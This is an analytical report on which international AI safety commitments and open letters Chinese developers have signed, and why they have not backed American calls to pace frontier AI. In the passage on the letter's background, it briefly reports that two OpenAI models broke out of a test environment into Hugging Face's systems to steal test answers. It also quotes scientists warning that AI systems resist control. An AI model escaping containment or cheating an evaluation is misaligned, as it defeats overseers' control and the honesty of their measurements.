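# Chinese AI developers and international AI safety commitments: why non-signatories matter for coordination proposals

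## What is a safety commitment, and what does signing one bind a developer to do?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers, nearly all of them American, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The signers expected AI systems to take over much of AI research soon, and they feared that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

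Since 2023, companies and governments have signed a series of documents about AI risk that people tend to call safety commitments. Only some have Chinese signatories. Chinese participation matters because Chinese developers are close behind American ones. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model of March 2026 only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. If pacing AI development works only when everyone near the frontier takes part, a missing Chinese signature could defeat it. But how much a signature matters depends a great deal on the kind of document signed.

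### What the signers asked for

The letter's signers wanted the ability to slow AI development later, under government-backed rules that would hold every company to the same limits at the same time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not have to believe that development should slow down in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this distinction explained much of the letter's support, since people who doubted that the moment had come could still sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, who had such doubts, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's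 chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and in September he called on the industry to begin slowing.

The letter stems from a worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. A model writes code, tunes the software that trains its successor and helps to design the experiments. The successor does the same work better, so the generation after that may arrive sooner. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, described an early form of this in a comment on the letter's site, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. He said that the models do more of the work every month and that the company's progress has sped up significantly, but that he is not sure where the effect will stop. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully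 automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much that would accelerate capabilities.

The worry gained some urgency a week before the letter, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signers wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, commented that no single lab or country can pace a frontier "everyone else is racing toward".

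The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted critics of the request. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Sinofsky's reply has some force against the chief executives who signed, but it does not answer the signers' argument that a company stopping alone would leave its rivals to advance the frontier. Catalini's question is close to the signers' own reason for wanting an international effort.

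Antitrust law gave the developers another reason to approach the US government. Rival companies that agree to develop more slowly may break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because a court could treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore recommends involving the government and possibly seeking an exemption through legislation.

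The signers did not define the mechanism, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, but others have tried to. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level may appear within a jurisdiction. Under that definition, someone has to choose the capability threshold and the jurisdiction, and a developer outside the jurisdiction is free to continue. Fist and colleagues would add verification, a way for parties to check that others keep to an agreement, because the parties here distrust one another.

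### Letters, pledges, declarations and treaties

An open letter like *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't bind anyone. Individuals sign it to state an opinion or make a request, and a signer who later changes their mind breaks no promise. Their signature doesn't commit their employer either. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". OpenAI and Anthropic did endorse the letter as companies, but OpenAI said only that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Even a letter that companies sign may contain no promise. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes one from the same month in which 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, lobbied against restrictions on openly published models but made no commitments.

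A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise about what it will do, which no law or treaty enforces. The main international example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits them to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to end work on any model whose risks they could not mitigate. But each company writes its own framework, so it decides in advance what would require it to stop.

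The newest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord doesn't oblige them to develop AI more slowly. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time,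 as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

A company that breaks such a promise mostly gets bad press. At the first of these summits, held in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024 three had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies also have a mixed record on the Seoul promise to publish a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy when twenty had agreed to produce one. In California, the law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, as Tam's *United States* explains,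 so they are now legally obliged to do roughly what the Seoul companies had offered to do voluntarily.

Governments sign declarations, which state shared aims and create political expectations but usually no legal duties. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties to the next declaration, but not China. A state that ignores a declaration it signed risks embarrassment and some loss of trust. Companies in a signatory state have promised nothing themselves, and their duties change only if their government makes a law or gives an order.

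A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. It usually takes effect only after a set number of states, or certain named ones, have ratified it, and its text sets out any inspections or penalties. No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An international pacing agreement exists only in proposals, including one by Lifland and colleagues. Such a treaty would still reach companies indirectly, through the laws each member state passed to carry it out.

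### The Chinese developers

Seven companies come up most often in discussions of Chinese frontier AI.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. It designed a method for cutting the computation and memory its models need, which other Chinese developers have adopted, as the researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with Alibaba among its backers, makes the Kimi models.
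- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. It appears under its old name, Zhipu.ai, among the first sixteen Seoul companies in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models, including the one that Stanford ranked just behind the American leader.
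- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language, speech and video models.

Many models from Chinese developers are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Hajdari compares this to publishing a recipe, and a closed model such as ChatGPT to a restaurant dish whose recipe is kept secret. Supporters of openness, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that it lets outside researchers audit a model and find its weaknesses. But it also complicates safety commitments, because a developer can switch off or repair a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. A promise to monitor a model in use therefore covers much less once the weights are public.

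Developers can also learn from one another's closed models through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The companies behind the open-weights letter called it a widely used and legitimate technique. Amodei wants a crackdown on what Anthropic regards as industrial-scale distillation.

### What a missing name means

A non-signatory is a developer or state whose name is absent from a commitment, whatever it does in practice. The absence is sometimes, but not always, a refusal. Anthropic, for example, did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position three days later. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to American calls for a slowdown by telling a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". That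 was also a refusal, though it came from a government adviser and not from any of the seven companies.

In other cases, nobody asked the Chinese developers to sign. The White House accord came out of a meeting between an American president and American executives, and at the same event Trump described the technology as a contest, chiefly with China, that would have "a winner and a loser". It would be odd to treat the absence of DeepSeek's signature as the company's decision. Even among those who attended, not everyone signed: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Western governments have also been absent from a Chinese-hosted initiative. The United States, Britain and the EU did not join when 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization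 in Shanghai in July 2026.

Some people may want to sign but lack permission. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly, and six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 267 did so anonymously. An engineer in Hangzhou with the same worries would have had more to consider than one in San Francisco, because signing meant petitioning a foreign government. Other absences follow from who is eligible to sign. Companies cannot join a declaration between states, and states cannot join a list of corporate pledges, so Zhipu could sign the corporate pledges at Seoul even though its government's name was missing from the declaration issued there.

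A developer's reason for not signing does not determine how it behaves. This report uses "outsider" for a developer or state that does not follow the limits that members of an agreement accept. A non-signatory that keeps to those limits, because its own government requires it or because it judges the risks the same way, is not an outsider. Chinese companies could be in this position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that Chinese and Western developers' safety promises agree enough that they could become an informal route to international rules. A company that signs and then ignores the limits is also an outsider. No pacing agreement is in force, so neither Chinese nor American developers can yet be outsiders to a limit on the speed of development.

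## Which commitments carry the names of Chinese developers, and which do not?

Six of the seven companies described above joined a Chinese industry safety pledge in December 2024, and two of those six, Z.ai and MiniMax, also signed the international commitments made at Seoul. The seventh, Moonshot AI, signed neither. Far fewer Chinese company names appear on the open letters, although Z.ai's chief executive signed the most demanding of them, a call to prohibit superintelligence.

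The table lists the main documents by date. Its last column groups signatories by employer, because many researchers from China work for American developers and signed as employees of those companies.

| Date | Document | Who could sign | Who signed | Chinese companies and academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Anyone | Over 30,000 people by February 2026 | No company leaders |
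| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | AI scientists and other notable figures | Over 370 at first, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Three academics among the early signers |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Z.ai (as Zhipu); MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025 |
| December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance commitments | Companies in China | 17 companies at first | All 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax |
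| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Anyone | Over 50,000 people | Z.ai's chief executive; academics including Andrew Yao |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 people on the first day | None on the first day |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Executives at a White House meeting | Six American executives | None |

### Two lists of companies

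Zhipu, as Z.ai then called itself, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that accepted the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, stressed in its announcement that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had taken part. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit because they had realised how little the commitments would be worth without the world's second AI power. Singer did not think the poor turnout necessarily showed a lack of interest.

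Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that they were MiniMax and 01.AI, which makes open-source language models, and that the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic joined with them. That brought the list to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. The UK government's page for the commitments shows no later additions. Singer's article came out ten days before these companies joined, so its description of Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory is out of date.

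DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot are not on the Seoul list. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) confirmed in November 2025 that DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business were absent. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in MiniMax and Zhipu, according to MLex, but those companies' commitments do not bind their investors, and Alibaba's Qwen models and Tencent's Hunyuan models remain outside the Seoul commitments.

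Most of the absentees signed a Chinese set of commitments seven months after Seoul. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium of Chinese companies and institutes that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published six safety commitments with seventeen first signatories (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei, 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek and Ant Group, as well as two state telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI company). ByteDance signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Some of these names can be hard to find in the English translation, which uses registered company names and translates a few literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu.

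Moonshot's absence from both lists is harder to dismiss than a minor company's would be. Willison said one reason people now take AI-accelerated research seriously is that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worry about this kind of work. However, the Alliance's list covers only the first companies to sign, so Moonshot's absence from it doesn't prove that the company refused.

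The ministry's involvement gives the Alliance commitments a standing in China that the Seoul commitments lack. Singer notes that earlier recommendations from Alliance working groups became the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company invited to sign in December 2024 probably took the invitation as an indication of what officials would want later. The Seoul invitation came from two foreign governments with no power over Chinese companies.

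### How the Seoul and Alliance texts compare

Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Alliance's text directly, because the two documents are so similar and share some identical language. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. The documents are similar on testing and transparency, but much less so on when a company has to stop.

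Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user might, to find out what harm it could do. Seoul companies agree to use internal and external testers and to look for "severe and novel threats". Alliance companies agree to test models before releasing or updating them, which is more definite about timing, but they do not mention outside testers. For large models, they emphasise general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could test all of this without finding out whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. Singer's summary, that both groups promise to red-team for severe threats, therefore slightly overstates the Alliance's commitment.

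The two texts differ more on risk thresholds, the levels of danger that a company fixes in advance. Under the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, each company must decide at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, give specific examples and explain its choices. It must then monitor how close its models come to that point. Alliance companies promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines", but they don't have to publish them, and their commitments don't cover what to do when a model exceeds one.

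The Seoul companies promised to give up a model, "in the extreme", if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The Alliance commitments contain no such promise. Their closest equivalent is a promise to set out processes for identifying and mitigating risks throughout development and deployment, which does not cover what a company must do if mitigation fails. This difference matters most for pacing, because no other clause in either document could require a company to halt work on a model. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have accepted the Seoul clause, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have signed only the Alliance commitments.

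The gap is smaller on transparency. Both groups promise to tell the public what their models can do, where people should use them and what their limitations are, and Alliance companies also promise to disclose how they govern safety. Seoul companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but should share more of it privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Because Seoul came with a deadline, outsiders can at least check whether a framework exists, although they disagree about Z.ai (Zhipu). The Future of Life Institute recorded that it had published one, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies without one.

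The Alliance text is stronger than the Seoul commitments on ordinary security. Its signatories promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from, and to encrypt operational data, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure and prepare for incidents. They also agree to take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models, though nobody has defined the term. Seoul companies promise to protect unreleased model weights, which matters much more to Anthropic or OpenAI than to a developer that intends to publish its weights anyway.

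The commitments also differ in scope. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", while the Alliance commitments have no such limit. A company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its models don't qualify as frontier models. On that reading, Z.ai could sign the Seoul commitments and have no obligations under them until it catches up. Singer suggests that the Alliance commitments omit red lines because the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to look as if it was overregulating.

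A revised version followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is both the ministry's think tank and the Alliance's secretariat, launched it with Tsinghua University and other institutions. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduced it in Chinese and English. The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and sharing experience in assessing risks, and a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk settings.

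The July 2025 version also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements," which companies had promised in the December 2024 text to assess in applications such as AI agents. That promise comes close to the American signers' fear of losing control. The new version doesn't list any companies, so it doesn't show which developers accepted the changes. The academy said only that it would work with the signatory companies to put the framework into practice.

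### The open letters before 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the pause letter in March 2023. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai counted more than 30,000 signatures by February 2026. Some leading researchers supported the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Nearly all American AI executives did not sign either, so the absence of Chinese executives shows little about China in particular.

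The Statement on AI Risk two months later is a better comparison, because American executives did sign it. The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, kept it to a single sentence on making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It proposed no restrictions, so a developer could agree with it without changing its work. TechNode (2023) found three Chinese experts among more than 370 early signers: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The signer list for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives their academic posts and also includes founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. DeepSeek's absence means little, since the company did not exist yet.

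The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025, when its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building such systems and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures in a newsletter and described the signers as the broadest group yet to back an open letter on AI safety.

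Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, was the only corporate leader from eight leading AI developers found to have signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a later check of the institute's own list of signers, found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from the leadership of those companies. It found no signers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

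In late 2025, the only chief executive in this group who publicly supported a ban on superintelligence was Zhang, who ran the Chinese company Z.ai. His signature committed Z.ai to nothing, so it is a poor reason to rank Z.ai's concern above Anthropic's. But it makes it hard to argue that no leader of a Chinese developer will sign a call for limits. The institute's check did not cover Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

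### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

A plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on 28 July 2026 has all 1,134 signatures from the first day. By its own count, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Three senior signers are listed under slightly different employers, such as the OpenAI Foundation, but belong with these four groups. Of the other 15 signers, six worked for Thinking Machines, an American start-up, and three for Inherent, another start-up. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Imbue, humans& and the research group EleutherAI had one each.

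No Chinese company appears on the first day's list, which shows employers even for anonymous signers. This finding does not cover later signers. By 2 August the total had grown to 1,324, and Willison noted that the newer names included Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, formerly of OpenAI.

Many developers outside China were also absent from the letter. thezvi described xAI, Musk's company, as the only one conspicuously missing, and evidently had not expected to see DeepSeek or Alibaba there. Of the twenty companies that accepted the Seoul commitments, only seven had any employees among the letter's first-day signers. The other thirteen include the three Chinese companies, Nvidia, IBM, Samsung, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral, the leading French developer, had one anonymous signer.

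The letter looks like the work of employees at four American companies, with a few supporters elsewhere. Even in those companies, most people did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided the number of signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. In principle, employees of any frontier AI company could sign, but the letter was addressed only to the US government.

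Some signers still raised China in their comments. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that coordination between American labs might be fairly straightforward, and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people "in China & the US" can all see that the others want to slow down. If Klingner is right, the letter meets half of that condition, because Chinese researchers can learn from it what many of their American colleagues think, but it gives the Americans no comparable evidence about researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

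### Chinese academics

Americans who want evidence of Chinese concern usually point to a small group of senior scientists. The best known is Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

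They also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. The participants called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

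Around the time of the Bletchley summit a few days later, Yao and other Chinese academics signed a call for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system down immediately. They also wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. No Chinese company has accepted anything as demanding in either the Seoul or the Alliance commitments.

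The later dialogues continued in this direction. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reproduces one of their statements, in which Yao and Zhang joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in warning that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. At the fifth meeting, in London, the scientists addressed a more immediate danger, calling on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

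The Chinese signers don't seem to be dissidents. Tsinghua publicised its professors' part in the London declaration. Zeng Yi discussed the superintelligence letter with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the state-run *China Daily* published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, collected statements by Chinese scientists and officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

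These signatures are good evidence that some educated people in China seriously worry about advanced AI and that scientists there can say so in public, but weak evidence about what the developers will do. Yao and Zeng do not decide what DeepSeek trains next or when Alibaba releases a model, whereas Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, have a large say in such decisions at their companies. In the Chinese record, Peng Zhang of Z.ai is the only person with comparable authority who has signed a call for limits. Z.ai's roots in Tsinghua, where Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work, may have encouraged him to sign, though this is a guess.

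## Why have Chinese developers not backed the calls to slow down?

Few leaders of Chinese AI companies have publicly explained why they haven't backed a slowdown, so any explanation has to rely on the companies' commercial position and on statements from officials, state media and a handful of employees. Two explanations fit this evidence best. Chinese developers think runaway self-improvement is further off than American developers do, and companies behind the leader would lose a great deal if a slowdown froze everyone's position. Amodei's September essay also called for tighter chip controls, which explains much of the official anger. But that can't explain why companies stayed out of the Seoul commitments, which didn't call for such controls.

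### Officials, state media and government advisers

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the call. Asked about the essay two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. He was objecting to how Amodei had described China, and did not say whether AI development should slow.

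The commerce ministry used stronger words, calling the essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Korea Times, however, presents the ministry's criticism as a reply to three American security agencies, which had just accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. If that is right, the ministry said less about the pace of AI development than Stan's account suggests.

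The *Global Times*, a nationalist state tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. An editorial in *China Daily*, also state-run, compared the three American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported. But the newspaper did not rule out an agreement on other terms. The same editorial said that China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the talks that the two governments had planned.

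Government advisers gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman had each published a new essay. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the forum. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist.

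Gong's comparison with aviation may support the case for slowing down more than his own. Aviation regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, however strong the demand, and a similar rule for AI would slow some releases.

### People inside the companies

The best-known response from inside a Chinese developer is a personal blog post that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He carries on because he thinks other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training. He sees "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

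Like Liu, many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* feel that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but Liu doesn't trust the people proposing a coordinated slowdown. He thinks AI could lead either to shared abundance or to a world like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources, and he expects the second if Anthropic keeps the best models. He compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu says he has stayed at DeepSeek because it gives powerful models away.

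NDTV Profit, summarising a report in Nikkei Asia, describes the post as a rejection of Amodei's idea. That goes a little beyond the passages Zhang quotes, which are about who should control advanced AI and contain no argument for fast progress. Liu was also speaking for himself, and by 18 September DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take the post down.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, was the most senior company figure to respond. He told reporters on 17 September that American developers have far more computing power and may therefore see risks that Chinese developers cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, though he also wanted a balance between development and managing risk. Xu has an interest in this conclusion because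 Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the hardware that a speed-up would need, although he added that the company already can't make enough to meet demand.

In their coverage of the September dispute, *The Straits Times* and *The Korea Times* quoted no founder or chief executive of the seven developers that this report follows, which do not include Huawei. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a long *Global Times* article on the debate, quoted none either. Some of these leaders may have spoken elsewhere, in Chinese or to their own staff. Z.ai's absence from this coverage is the most surprising, because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence less than a year earlier.

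The companies' plans suggest little interest in slowing down. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reported that, according to investor-meeting notes widely circulated in China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend the company's first outside funding, about 50 billion yuan, within half a year. On 22 September Alibaba announced plans for Qwen models two to four times the size of its August flagship, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, which relays reporting by Nikkei. The same article lists sixteen new models from ten leading Chinese companies that month. Models take a long time to develop, so the September releases can't be a response to the essay.

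### An American request to an American government

The simplest explanation is that nobody wrote the proposals with Chinese companies in mind. *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to act. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic吁AI公司放缓开发 OpenAI与马斯克赞同*, Amodei used his essay to ask for cooperation with China and for relief from American antitrust law so that American companies could coordinate. *China Daily*'s remark about the guest list is fair to that extent. Amodei wanted China in an eventual agreement, but no Chinese company helped draft the plan.

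The lack of an invitation explains well why Chinese developers did not sign the July letter, and it fully explains their absence from the White House accord, which only people at the meeting could sign. It is a weaker explanation for why they did not endorse the essay. Altman and Musk needed no invitation to endorse it, and a Chinese founder could also have posted a sentence of full or conditional support. At least one American politician did ask Chinese labs to help pace the frontier. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, made this request in the same week that Xu told the labs to speed up.

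The organisers of the Seoul summit approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed in time, so an invitation was evidently not enough. This only partly tests whether including Chinese companies would win their support, because the organisers were foreign governments asking them to accept a text rather than help write one. No one has yet let Chinese companies help write a pacing proposal.

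### The chip demands

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. A Chinese executive who endorsed the whole essay would have endorsed limits on their own company's access to computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in The Korea Times, asked what cooperation would look like if the US wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator in China, more bluntly told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that pacing will need China but openly wants to widen the American lead.

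When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, many people in China had already formed a view of his motives. Anthropic's earlier actions had given them reasons to do so. It had restricted Chinese-controlled companies' use of its models in September 2025, and in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reported that Beijing already regarded Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper that advised Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. State journalists attacked the paper in Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

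Amodei links his demand for chip controls to his call for a slowdown because he fears that if America limits itself in the belief that China will follow, and China doesn't, China could gain geopolitical dominance. Chip controls make a slowdown easier for Americans to accept because they reduce that danger, but they also make it harder for Chinese companies to accept.

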